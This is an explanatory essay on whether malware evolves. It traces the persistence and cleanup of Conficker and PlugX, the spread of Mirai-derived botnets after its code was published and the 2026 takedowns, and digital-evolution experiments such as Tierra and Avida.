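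The versions of Conficker already in circulation did not persist equally well, which is sorting among variants. The newest, version C, fell from more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while A and B together levelled off at around six million. If A and B also stood at six million in April, C's share fell from about 14% to about 6%.

We can't easily tell whether C's own traits caused the decline. Publicity about C may have led owners to remove it sooner. C may also have been bad at spreading. The Rendon Group's table of versions lists no way for it to reach new machines, though Piscitello's lists several. If its traits did cause the decline, this was subset selection, because nothing produced new variants after the author stopped.

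### Six years of cleaning up

Defenders measured the infection by running servers, called sinkholes, at the addresses they had blocked and logging every machine that connected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these logs to track Conficker in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014.

The logs record IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, and these are a poor guide to the number of machines. A German household typically received a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. Over a week, one infected German computer might look like seven. Asghari and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the addresses that appeared in each hour. This misses computers that are switched off but allows a fair comparison of trends.

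They tried epidemic models too, and gave them up. The basic versions assume that rates of infection and cleaning stay constant, which is plausible for a few weeks but not for six years, and in some countries quite different combinations of rates fitted the data equally well. They instead fitted a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a fixed percentage:

infected machines = H × e^(−δt)

H is the height of the peak, t is the number of weeks since the peak, and δ is the weekly rate of decline. In the median country δ was 0.009, so the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate the number halves in about 18 months, and nearly a tenth of the infections remain after five years. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Almost a million machines worldwide were still infected at the end of the study.

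Conficker infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, some 20 months after version E, so the worm kept growing in many places after people had stopped improving it. Asghari and colleagues think that it peaked when it ran out of unprotected machines, and that it declined as machines were gradually cleaned and replaced. They found no sign that a particular event, such as an arrest or a new update, caused the decline.

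Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national campaigns in which internet providers warned customers about infections and helped remove them. Infections fell no faster in these countries than elsewhere. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that a difference as large as the one observed would often arise by chance. With so few campaigns to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

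Participants in the German and Dutch campaigns said they had passed on data about Conficker, so the providers may have ignored the data because the botnet no longer had an operator. Two North American providers did contact their customers, and reported that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. However, both providers had comparatively few infections, as did Finland, which had been notifying the owners of infected machines since 2005. Persistent effort by providers may therefore help, even though the national campaigns had no measurable effect.

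### The latest counts

Figures for Conficker since 2014 measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. DomainTools, a company that tracks internet addresses, reported over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared. Trend Micro, a security firm, reported 2.5 million infections for 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. A yearly tally of infections can include the same machine more than once, so the higher figure need not mean the worm had recovered. A few years later Bitdefender, another security firm, registered up to 150,000 detections a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*.

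Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, report that Conficker is still spreading in factories, refineries and other industrial sites, though nobody seems to have published a worldwide count for 2025 or 2026. Their employer, the security firm Dragos, often finds between 10 and 70 different old infections on one network. The programs do not displace one another, so an old worm can persist alongside newer ones without improving.

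### Machines that nobody maintains

The epidemic model's two worked examples help explain this. Suppose the same worm, with β at 0.5, reaches two separate networks. Staff clean machines quickly on the first, where γ is 0.6, and slowly on the second, where γ is 0.1. The worm disappears from the first network and infects 80% of the second. If the second network contains 5% of all machines, the worm settles at 4% of the total, even though most owners are doing enough to eliminate it.

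Real infections were concentrated in much the same way. Asghari and colleagues found that infection peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of unlicensed software as in countries with low rates, after allowing for technological development and the use of vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their software. In many countries Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of vulnerable Windows versions, so the owners of infected machines were evidently slower than other people to replace their computers.

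Neglect of this kind also leaves a machine open to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more recent botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Changing and shared addresses could inflate this figure, but comparing the lists day by day still gave an overlap of 6%.

Industrial sites have better reasons for leaving old machines alone. Carhart and Hoff describe control systems that are meant to run for decades, on versions of Windows that current antivirus software does not support. Replacing a system can cost millions, the original supplier may no longer exist, and some contracts forbid any modification. A site may be able to stop work for updates only once or twice a year. Removing a worm is also risky. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a note that accompanied the study, mentions mishandled responses that almost put companies out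 of business. When a worm seems to be doing little harm, leaving it in place can look safer.

Isolation from the internet can even protect a worm. WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, slowed after a researcher activated an online off switch. Networks with no internet connection never receive the signal, and Carhart and Hoff report that the worm still circulates on some of them.

### PlugX after its operators left

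Conficker might be a special case, since so many people fought over it. PlugX, which had a quieter history, is a family of programs for controlling other people's computers. The US government attributes one version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. Around 2020, a variant appeared that could spread by itself.

All known copies of this variant connected to a single internet address. In September 2023, Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the French security company Sekoia took over the address, which cost them $7 according to The Record. They had expected a few thousand infected machines to connect, but between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses did so every day, and more than 2.5 million over six months. SC Media's *Infections with abandoned PlugX USB worm continue to be prevalent* reports that over 80% of the infections were in about 15 countries, led by Nigeria, India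 and China.

These figures count IP addresses, not machines. A report on cur.at explains that the worm sent no identifier that could tell one machine from another. Several office computers that share an address therefore count once, while a laptop whose address keeps changing counts many times. Changing addresses could account for much of the gap between the daily figure and the six-month total.

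*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) described the botnet as "dead", meaning that its operators could no longer direct it. It is unclear why they gave it up, but they had not kept an address that cost $7. They had abandoned one version of PlugX, and other variants were still in use in 2024.

In July 2024 the French authorities began a PlugX clean-up and shared the method with other countries through Europol, the European Union's police agency. The clean-up reached about a hundred organisations in France and five other countries in little more than a week, according to SC Media's *Joint France, Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections*. The FBI ran a parallel operation under court warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department says the FBI's operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, and that owners were typically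 unaware of the infection.

*FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The FBI cleaned about a tenth as many machines, but the difference is not a count of the infections left, because one machine can use many addresses and some owners had probably replaced or cleaned theirs in the meantime.

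The clean-up method is more informative. According to Courthouse News, the authorities used a command already built into PlugX that made each copy delete itself. The same command worked on thousands of machines, as we would expect if the copies had stayed alike. If the copies had varied, any that did not respond to the command would have survived and multiplied, as resistant bacteria do after a course of antibiotics. Copies on machines that never contact the server will also have survived, but because of their location, which their descendants do not inherit.

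### Persistence is not adaptation

A population persists if it continues to exist, and it adapts if its heritable traits change in ways that make its members better at surviving or multiplying. Conficker improved for five months and has persisted for 18 years, but for different reasons. Its author made the improvements. Nearly a million machines changed to version C because the author sent new code to the existing copies. If the units in the Price equation are infected machines, this change belongs to the term for change within members of the population, not the term for sorting among them.

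Selection may have been at work since 2009 without anyone noticing, and the steady decline that Asghari and colleagues measured does not rule this out. If one copy in a million had been immune to cleaning, and the number of immune copies had stayed constant while the rest fell by 37% a year, immune copies would have needed about 30 years to make up half the population. A study that ended in 2014 would have missed this shift.

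The better evidence is that people who remove the worm today find nothing new. Carhart and Hoff wrote in 2026 that Conficker "is still the same malware we dealt with in 2009." They did not set out to compare samples systematically, but as experienced practitioners they would have found it hard to miss a new version that spread noticeably better.

Selection had plenty of opportunity to act, since millions of copies were at risk of removal by computer owners, but the copies lacked variation. Conficker accepts updates only if they carry its author's digital signature, so nobody else could easily revise the copies already running. The botnet Mirai developed differently because its author published the code and other people rewrote it. Accidental mutation could in principle supply variation without a programmer, but neither Conficker nor PlugX is known to have gained a successful new version that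 way.

A worm can become fitter without changing. On the industrial networks that Carhart and Hoff describe, antivirus subscriptions lapse, security programs crash and nobody restarts them, and firewall exceptions accumulate over the years. In the model, γ falls and β may rise. Infections can then grow because the defences have decayed, though someone who saw only the number of infections might conclude that the worm had become better at evading them.

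## Mirai and its descendants: botnets built from published code

Mirai appeared in August 2016, and its source code became public at the end of September. Others could then copy and change the program, which nobody could easily do with Conficker. Many variants have since competed for the same devices, so researchers can compare those that spread with those that did not.

Mirai infected home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders. Its operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic from many machines. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), two of Mirai's three creators ran a company that sold Minecraft game servers protection from such attacks, and they used the botnet to attract customers. In September 2016 Mirai hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second,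 35 times the size of the average attack on the site. All three creators later pleaded guilty, but by then other people had the code.

### From one address to 600,000 devices

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, traced the outbreak to a single internet address on 1 August 2016. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in the first ten minutes and 64,500 in the first 20 hours. Early on, the number doubled about every 75 minutes, slower than older worms such as Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (9 minutes). In September Mirai held 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, then fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

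To get these figures, the researchers monitored 4.7 million IP addresses for unsolicited traffic. Infected devices kept contacting these addresses, and a quirk in Mirai's code made their traffic easy to recognise. Over seven months, this traffic came from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the peak number of infected devices. The researchers therefore counted only the devices active at the start of each hour, much as others had done for Conficker.

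Infections peaked after a new variant began infecting another type of router in late November, which roughly doubled the total. They then declined, mostly because of defenders. The total fell back after the German provider Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers. Between September and February, the largest drops in infections were at a few internet providers. Telefónica Colombia's infections fell by 98.5%, or more than 38,000 devices, which suggests that some providers had taken action against Mirai.

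### What publication changed

Mirai was changing before its code was published. In August and September its creators enabled it to infect more kinds of device and remove competing malware. Until publication, its history resembled Conficker's first months, when the author wrote every new version. After the code was published on 30 September, new variants no longer depended on one group of people.

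Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 samples of Mirai and found 33 sets of control servers, the machines from which operators direct a botnet. No two sets shared any infrastructure. The researchers could not prove that each set had a different operator, but many people were clearly running their own versions. By mid-October two newer botnets had overtaken the original. The operators also attacked each other, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers the researchers identified.

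The copies inherited the original's mistakes along with its useful features. Griffioen and Doerr (2020), in *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things*, used a flaw in Mirai's random number generation to work out when each device was infected. The method also worked on the variants because they had the same flaw. Another mistake sometimes let rival malware infect a device that Mirai already controlled, and most descendants kept that too. Shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying, whereas several programmers could have thought of the same useful features independently.

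Once the code was published, each operator could change or shut down their own botnet, much as a breeder controls their own stock, but nobody could withdraw the code or decide which variants would dominate.

### A contest for the same devices

Griffioen and Doerr set up 7,500 decoy devices and recorded 300 million attempts to break into them. The full study, reprinted in Griffioen's doctoral thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), identified 39 variants on 203,920 infected machines in early 2018. A variant called MIORI had infected 75,249 of them, and the version still named Mirai had infected 62,235. Only ten variants had infected more than 2,000 machines.

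Restarting a device removed the infection but left the device as vulnerable as before, so any botnet that found it could infect it. Devices were reinfected after 33 hours on average, but after only an hour and a half when the same variant returned. About 88% of new infections were on devices that had been infected before. Most devices had only one variant throughout the study, but about 28,000 switched from one variant to another at least once.

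The contest among the variants was close to zero-sum. On an average day they gained 27,182 devices in total and lost 26,757. Griffioen and Doerr estimated that each infection led to an average of 1.0033 others, barely enough to keep the population from shrinking. They concluded that the botnets would have died out if operators had not kept reinfecting devices from their own servers. Conficker, by contrast, kept spreading for years without its author.

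Large botnets found vacant devices faster. The correlation between a botnet's initial size and the time it took to gain new devices was −0.50. Size therefore accounts for a quarter of the variation between variants (the square of the correlation), although Griffioen and Doerr write that it can explain half. A variant could owe part of its success to an early start rather than to its code. All the variants shrank during the study, so size did not guarantee further growth.

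A botnet's success also depended on which network the devices were on. On one large network, devices infected with MIORI restarted after 106 minutes on average and those infected with another variant, MASUTA, after 32, probably because both programs made them crash. Infections with Hajime, a rival botnet, lasted nine times as long as the average for that network. But Hajime did not drive out the others. *Before Toasters Rise Up*, a survey from 2018, still called Mirai a dominant actor that "has to coexist" with Hajime and a third botnet, IoT Reaper. A program that suits one network may do badly on another, so several can persist at once.

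### Which traits spread, and whether they helped

Nearly all the descendants kept the core of Mirai's code. Many operators changed its target list, which determines the device models a variant can infect. Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 new versions of that list in four months. Some variants could also infect more types of router.

If such changes were the main cause of success, the most altered botnets should have been among the largest. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the botnets' relative sizes from how often infected devices looked up their control servers through one large American internet provider. The table shows the five largest botnets and the one that changed its target list fastest.

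| Botnet | Rank | Most look-ups in a day | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 61,440 | None found |
| 1 | 2 | 58,335 | The original botnet |
| 2 | 3 | 36,378 | Several, including new types of router |
| 13 | 4 | 9,657 | None listed |
| 7 | 5 | 9,467 | A new type of router |
| 23 | 19 | Not given | Rapid additions to the target list |

The largest of the 33 botnets showed no sign of changes to its code, and the one whose code changed fastest ranked 19th in size. Changing the code was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

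The table may still understate the effect a good change could have. Botnet 2 had its busiest day on 21 October, a month before it could infect the new type of router. Many of those routers were in Europe, where an American provider would not have seen the look-ups. The worldwide count rose sharply but briefly in late November, and infections appeared at European providers that had barely featured before. The new ability very probably caused that rise, since the timing and location both fit.

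MASUTA is a second case. After its operator adapted it to an old model of video recorder, it took over 2,645 devices in Vietnam in a single day, growing from 810 to 3,455. This is good evidence that a heritable trait caused growth. But the trait helped only until the supply of those recorders ran out, and MASUTA never came close to the size of MIORI.

It is harder to tell whether selection favoured the ability to remove rivals. The ability was common among the descendants, but Mirai already had it the day before the code became public, so they could all have inherited it without selection. A fairer test compares variants that did it well with variants that did it badly. Griffioen and Doerr found 5,680 devices that MIORI shared with another variant, but none that MASUTA shared. On average, 8.9% of infected devices had more than one variant, so MASUTA would have shared about 475 of its 5,338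 devices if it had been no better than the rest at removing rivals. MASUTA did keep rivals out, which may have helped it, but MIORI was still 14 times as large, so other differences mattered more.

Traits also passed between botnets that were already running. Operators copied entries from their rivals' target lists, much as Meta copied TikTok's feed. Small botnets copied the most, and large ones took entries only from other large ones. Operators may have been imitating success, but a large botnet's list is also easier to obtain, whether or not it is better, because the botnet tries to infect more machines, including any decoys its rivals have set up.

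Griffioen's thesis, which also covers other kinds of attacker, reports a "surprising lack of sophistication and evolution". This fits the evidence on Mirai well. Publishing the code led to many variants, and a few changes clearly gave an advantage for a time, but much of the competition was between programs that differed little.

### From Mirai to Aisuru and Kimwolf

In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, which used data up to May 2020, Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues still counted the Mirai family among the dominant kinds of malware on household devices. In early 2025, Mirai-based traffic was the third most common type of attack on networks, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare quoted by Censys.

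The record attacks of the following months came from newer botnets. Censys describes Aisuru, which researchers first identified in 2024, as derived from Mirai. It describes Kimwolf, which appeared in October 2025, as a variant of Aisuru for Android devices such as television boxes. If Censys is right, both descend from the Mirai code published in 2016.

Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* (2026) gives evidence for some of these relationships from a study of five botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid, Mossad and Cecilio. The researchers found the same unusual change to an encryption routine in botnets that had seemed unrelated, and the same 15 numbers in the same order in the settings of two of them. These details are unlikely to be coincidences, so some of the botnets must have shared code or developers. But the details do not show how much of Mirai's code remains in any of them.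 Cecilio shared some of the others' resources but used different underlying code. Behaving like Mirai does not prove descent from it either. Censys mentions a program called BotenaGo that attacks devices in much the same way but does not use Mirai's code.

The new botnets were much larger than Mirai. Nokia cites an estimate by the security firm XLab that Kimwolf held 1.8 million devices, three times Mirai's peak. The largest attacks grew even more, from 6.5 terabits per second in February 2025 to 33 in October, according to Nokia's network security business, Nokia Deepfield (2026). The October peak was about 53 times the traffic that hit Krebs's website in 2016.

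That increase was partly due to faster household connections, so it doesn't measure how much the software had improved. In North America, the average bandwidth of an infected device rose by 75% in the year to mid-2025, according to another Nokia Deepfield presentation. There were also many more devices to infect. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) attributes much of the growth to residential proxies, services that route their customers' traffic through other people's home connections, often without the owners' knowledge. It cites analysts' estimates that this business grew in five years from under $100 million a year to between $2 billion and $3 billion, largely because AI companies wanted to collect training data from websites that restrict such collection. Kimwolf spread by exploiting a weakness in proxy software already on devices. Nokia sells protection against DDoS attacks and so has an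 interest in stressing the danger, but Censys also concludes that the supply of vulnerable devices had changed more than the sophistication of the attacks.

### The takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices. Court documents attribute over 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, over 90,000 to JackSkid, over 25,000 to Kimwolf and over 1,000 to Mossad. American investigators seized web addresses and servers, with help from more than 20 companies and other organisations. In May the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man on charges of running Kimwolf.

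The botnets fared differently after the takedown. Only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers remained active, but within four months a public list contained more than twice as many servers as it had before the takedown. Censys warns that volunteers compile this list and that it contains errors. Extra attention after the takedown could also have led people to report more servers.

Kimwolf did not recover. Nokia reports that more than 20 smaller botnets replaced it and launched at least as many attacks a day. The typical attack came from 20,000 to 30,000 devices instead of hundreds of thousands. Activity in the United States fell and stayed lower, while increased activity in Brazil made up much of the difference.

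Nokia also reports that the number of devices taking part in attacks on a given day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million over the year to June 2026. About nine of those twelve months came before the takedown, so the rise does not show that the takedown made matters worse.

### Do takedowns select for hardier botnets?

Takedowns could remove the weak botnets and leave the resistant ones to multiply. That would be selection only if the survivors were already more resistant before the takedown, and not if their operators made them so by redesigning the software afterwards.

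Published code can undo this kind of selection because police can seize servers but cannot remove the code from everyone who has a copy. Suppose that 90 of every 100 infected devices belong to botnets that police can easily shut down, and 10 belong to hardier ones. A takedown frees 81 of the 90, leaving the hardier botnets with 10 of the remaining 19 infected devices, or 53%. If all the surviving botnets grow at the same rate until they have retaken the 81 devices, the hardier ones keep their 53% share. But if newcomers using the old code take all 81, the hardier botnets' share falls back to 10%.

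The botnets that grew after recent takedowns look more like newcomers and rivals than resistant survivors. After an American operation against a major botnet in August 2025, others took over the freed devices within days, according to Nokia's *DDoS in 2025*. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that a new Mirai-based variant was already competing for devices and removing rival malware at about the time of the March operation. Nokia says Kimwolf fragmented, which suggests that its successors descend from it. But Nokia also says that Kimwolf's method is now public and that more than two dozen other groups use it, so some of the 20 successors may be unrelated botnets that took its place.

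Sality, a botnet of ordinary computers that had been active since at least 2003, is the best example of a survivor that differed from other botnets beforehand. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, explains that its infected machines communicated directly with one another, so there was no central server to seize. When authorities in four countries disrupted it at the end of August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike called it the most complex botnet takeover it had carried out. Sality's design very probably helped it last. But one long-lived botnet cannot show that takedowns made such designs more common, especially since anyone trying to explain its age would naturally pick out its most unusual feature.

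Griffioen and Doerr found that in 2018 almost every Mirai variant depended on a few central servers that defenders could have blocked. Only two variants had changed this substantially. The central servers that Griffioen and Doerr identified stayed active throughout the study, so operators were under little pressure to develop more resilient designs.

Nokia's researchers found that by 2026 the Aisuru group's five botnets received instructions in five different ways, so that losing one would not affect the others. The developers had put this in place before the March operation, which nevertheless disrupted four of the five. Nokia describes the arrangement as deliberate, and there is no record of less resilient versions that earlier takedowns had eliminated. The developers may have learned from what happened to other people's botnets, but that would be foresight rather than selection. Marzano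 and colleagues found that Mirai's operators used more resilient infrastructure than those of its predecessor, Bashlite, but did not show that takedowns were the reason.

There is also little evidence that operators redesigned their software after the March operation. Proxy operators moved their control servers elsewhere and were back to their earlier level within weeks. This shows that they could replace what they had lost, but moving a server does not give the software a new trait. For Aisuru, the published figures count servers and do not show whether the 9% that stayed active differed from the rest, or whether the code changed afterwards.

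Takedowns may have selected against large botnets. Police and companies put most effort into the botnets that cause the most damage, so a botnet of 25,000 devices attracts less attention than one of 1.8 million. The shift to smaller botnets after March fits this explanation, but Nokia attributes it to competition among many groups for the same devices. If only competition keeps the botnets small, one of them should eventually outgrow the others, as MIORI did. But operators who fear arrest might keep theirs small even when they could expand.

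In July 2026 the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a proxy network, and an associated botnet called Popa, both of which had infected devices with Mirai variants (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). In August American authorities disrupted another botnet of household devices, which a hacking group linked to China had used to hide its attacks (Ahmed, 2026, *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers*). If takedowns are selecting for resistance, future operations like these should leave a growing share of control servers running, and traits that were once rare should be common in the surviving software.

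## Mutating viruses, and programs that evolve in closed experiments

People wrote Mirai's variants, just as Conficker's author wrote each version of that worm, so neither history shows whether malware can evolve without a programmer. Such evolution would require copies that change on their own. Viruses that alter their own code have existed since the early 1990s, so they are the obvious cases to examine.

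### Changes of appearance and changes of function

Early antivirus programs recognised a virus by a characteristic sequence in its code. Some virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which encrypt or rearrange their code each time they copy themselves. The copies look different but do the same things, so there is no functional variation between them.

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, compared viruses with a list of nine properties of living things. Viruses carry a description of themselves and grow in number, but he concluded that they do not evolve, because polymorphic viruses change their structure at random without changing their function. Some IBM PC viruses had more than a dozen variants that did differ in function, but he attributed these to programmers. The DenZuk virus finds and overwrites copies of another virus, Brain, which resembles predation,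 but someone wrote it to do so.

A new appearance could still help a copy survive if scanners missed it, but when each copy's appearance is random, its offspring don't inherit the one that worked. If a scanner misses 10% of all possible appearances, for example, it will also miss 10% of the surviving copies' offspring, the same share as before. The virus therefore meets Lewontin's conditions of variation and differential success, but not inheritance.

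The offspring do inherit the routine that produces the disguises, and a virus family with a good routine may well outlast one without. Smith (2014) makes this distinction in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, a study of 8,530 malware families and major variants that appeared between 1986 and 2013. He compares the disguises to silent mutations in genetics, which have no effect on the organism. He writes that all new variants found so far "have been human designed".

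### Accidental mutations

That is slightly too strong, because accidents have also produced variants. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) describes two cases. In the first, random damage changed code that a copy of CIH, a Windows virus, did not need. The altered virus could still replicate, and most scanners missed it.

The second case involved macro viruses, which are written as macros, the small programs that Microsoft Word documents can contain. A bug in Word randomly corrupted these viruses and created thousands of variants. Many could still spread, because the original viruses contained instructions for handling errors and Word often skipped the damaged parts.

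Spafford mentions a third source of unplanned variation. Two strains of a Macintosh virus could interact to form infections unlike either parent, but the offspring usually could not reproduce.

Iliopoulos and his co-authors still concluded that "self-evolving malware has yet to appear", apart from some failed attempts. They argue that copies that all do the same thing cannot differ in reproductive success. Their CIH example suggests an exception. If scanners identify a virus by its appearance, and the virus passes on an accidental change in appearance, the changed copies can outlive the others. That would be selection without a programmer, though on a very small scale. Nobody seems to have measured whether the damaged copies became more common, and Iliopoulos and his co-authors do not report that either accident gave a virus a new ability.

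The random variants seem to have done little to help macro viruses survive. According to Smith, macro viruses had disappeared as a major source of malware by 2006, after Microsoft made Word prompt users before running macros and antivirus programs improved. Any accidental variant that could get past these defences did not spread widely enough to prevent the decline.

### Parasites in Tierra

In closed experiments, programs have evolved new functions many times. One of the first was Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware. Ray wrote in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that computer viruses and worms can replicate but "fortunately" cannot evolve. He simulated the computer partly for safety, because programs on a simulated computer are only data to the real machine and cannot run anywhere else.

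Tierra's memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started with a single program, the ancestor, whose 80 instructions did nothing except copy the program. Each copy got regular turns on a simulated processor, and Ray neither set the programs a task nor scored them. Once the memory was about 80% full, Tierra began removing programs, generally the oldest and those that had made the most errors. It also flipped one bit at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about one new program in every 12 to 31 contained a copying error.

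Parasites usually appeared in Tierra within a few million instructions. A Tierra program finds its parts by searching for short marker patterns. In the ancestor, the marker for the copying routine differs by one bit from the marker for the end of the program. If a mutation flips that bit, the program identifies the start of its copying routine as its end. It then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring contain only the first 45.

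These short offspring have no copying routine, so they cannot reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra can run each other's code, although they cannot overwrite it, so the offspring can use a neighbour's copying routine. Near such a host, they have an advantage because they have fewer instructions to copy.

Resistance to the parasites evolved too. The 45-instruction parasite coexisted with the ancestor in a stable cycle when Ray put them next to each other, but it reproduced a little and then died out when he put it between two copies of a 79-instruction program that had evolved in Tierra. Resistant programs dominated some populations for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could use them as hosts. Other programs became what Ray calls hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves, which drove the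 parasites to extinction.

All this variation was functional and inherited, and nobody chose which variants to keep, so it was ecosystem selection. Ray did influence the direction of selection through the rules of the environment. If every program gets an equal amount of processor time, small programs have an advantage because they need fewer steps to make a copy. Ray could change the allocation to favour large ones. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

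### A complex function in Avida

Tierra's programs became better at copying themselves and at exploiting each other. Avida, a later system, also rewards programs for calculations unrelated to copying. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complicated ability can arise from random changes.

Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions let a program copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. A program that performed any of nine logic functions received extra processing time, so it could copy itself faster. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and returns a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had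 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The researchers traced each line of descent and counted every generation in which a program differed from its parent as one step. EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps.

In the population the researchers studied most closely, the function EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 made the program fitter, 48 made no difference and 18 made it less fit. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of these also served simpler functions. The step just before had destroyed one of the simplest functions, cutting the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for the improvement that followed.

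The most informative comparison was with 50 populations rewarded only for EQU. None of them evolved it, although they tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. No single simpler function was essential. When Lenski and colleagues withdrew the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, 34% of populations still evolved EQU. Its evolution depended on enough of the intermediate stages bringing some benefit of their own.

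Evolution in Avida depends on people even though nobody writes the variants, because the researchers decided which calculations to reward and by how much. Malware on the internet has no comparable series of rewards, unless partial versions of a new ability happen to help it spread.

### Replicators from random code

People wrote the first program in both Tierra and Avida. The experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead started with 131,072 random programs, each a string of 64 characters in a very simple programming language. In each round, the researchers joined the programs in pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split it again. The code could overwrite itself and its partner, so a program that happened to copy itself over its partner could spread. In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

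They attributed this mainly to the way programs modified themselves and each other. Some of the same researchers have since revised that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that detects a single self-copying program before it spreads. Interacting programs produced the first one after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs from uniformly random characters took 29 million attempts, but only 94,000 when the researchers made working instructions much more common among the characters. They concluded that interaction is necessary for self-copying programs to spread but not for finding them. The source of the variation also matters greatly, since changing the mix of characters cut the number of random attempts needed by a factor of about 300.

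Whether self-copying programs emerge also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none emerge in SUBLEQ, a language with only one type of instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 characters long, much longer than the first ones to appear in other languages, so it was far less likely to arise by chance.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave random programs tasks like Avida's. It started with 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, which ran on a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The programs were divided into 32 groups, and each group had its own equation to calculate. Solving the equation raised a program's chance of being paired with another from 30% to as much as 100%, but the program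 still had to copy itself.

The first self-copying programs used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved equations fell. Shorter ones later replaced them, leaving room for calculation. Selection for copying alone can therefore remove other abilities, at least until a shorter way of copying appears. Populations working on one hard equation in isolation failed, as Avida's did when only EQU brought a reward. Cicala and colleagues found that populations solved the hard equations reliably only when programs from different groups occasionally met, which let solutions to easy equations serve as starting points.

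### Why ordinary code evolves badly

Ray designed Tierra's language to withstand random changes. It has only 32 instructions. He calculated that some versions of the language used in the programming game Core War have about 100 billion, if the same instruction with different numbers attached counts as a different instruction. Tierra's programs also find their parts by searching for patterns. In most machine code (the basic instructions that a processor runs), a jump instead specifies an exact position, so adding or removing one instruction can send later jumps to the wrong place.

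According to Iliopoulos and his co-authors, the chance that a mutation leaves a working program ranges from several percent to tens of percent in languages built for evolution. They put the chance at fractions of a percent in x86, the machine code of most personal computers.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how this affects the supply of useful variants. One working variant in 1,000 is assumed to spread better than its parent. The first two rows differ only in the language. In the third, copying errors are also rare, because ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly.

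| Setting | Copies with a random change | Changed copies that work | Copies needed for one improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language built for evolution | 1 in 10 | 30% | About 33,000 |
| Ordinary code, frequent errors | 1 in 10 | 0.3% | About 3.3 million |
| Ordinary code, rare errors | 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | About 330 billion |

With the figures in the last row, a worm that made ten million copies of itself would have only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of producing a better variant. Improvements that need several changes are even less likely, because the program has to keep working after each one. If each random change has a 30% chance of leaving the program working, 27 in 1,000 programs survive three changes in a row. If the chance is 0.3%, only 27 in a billion do.

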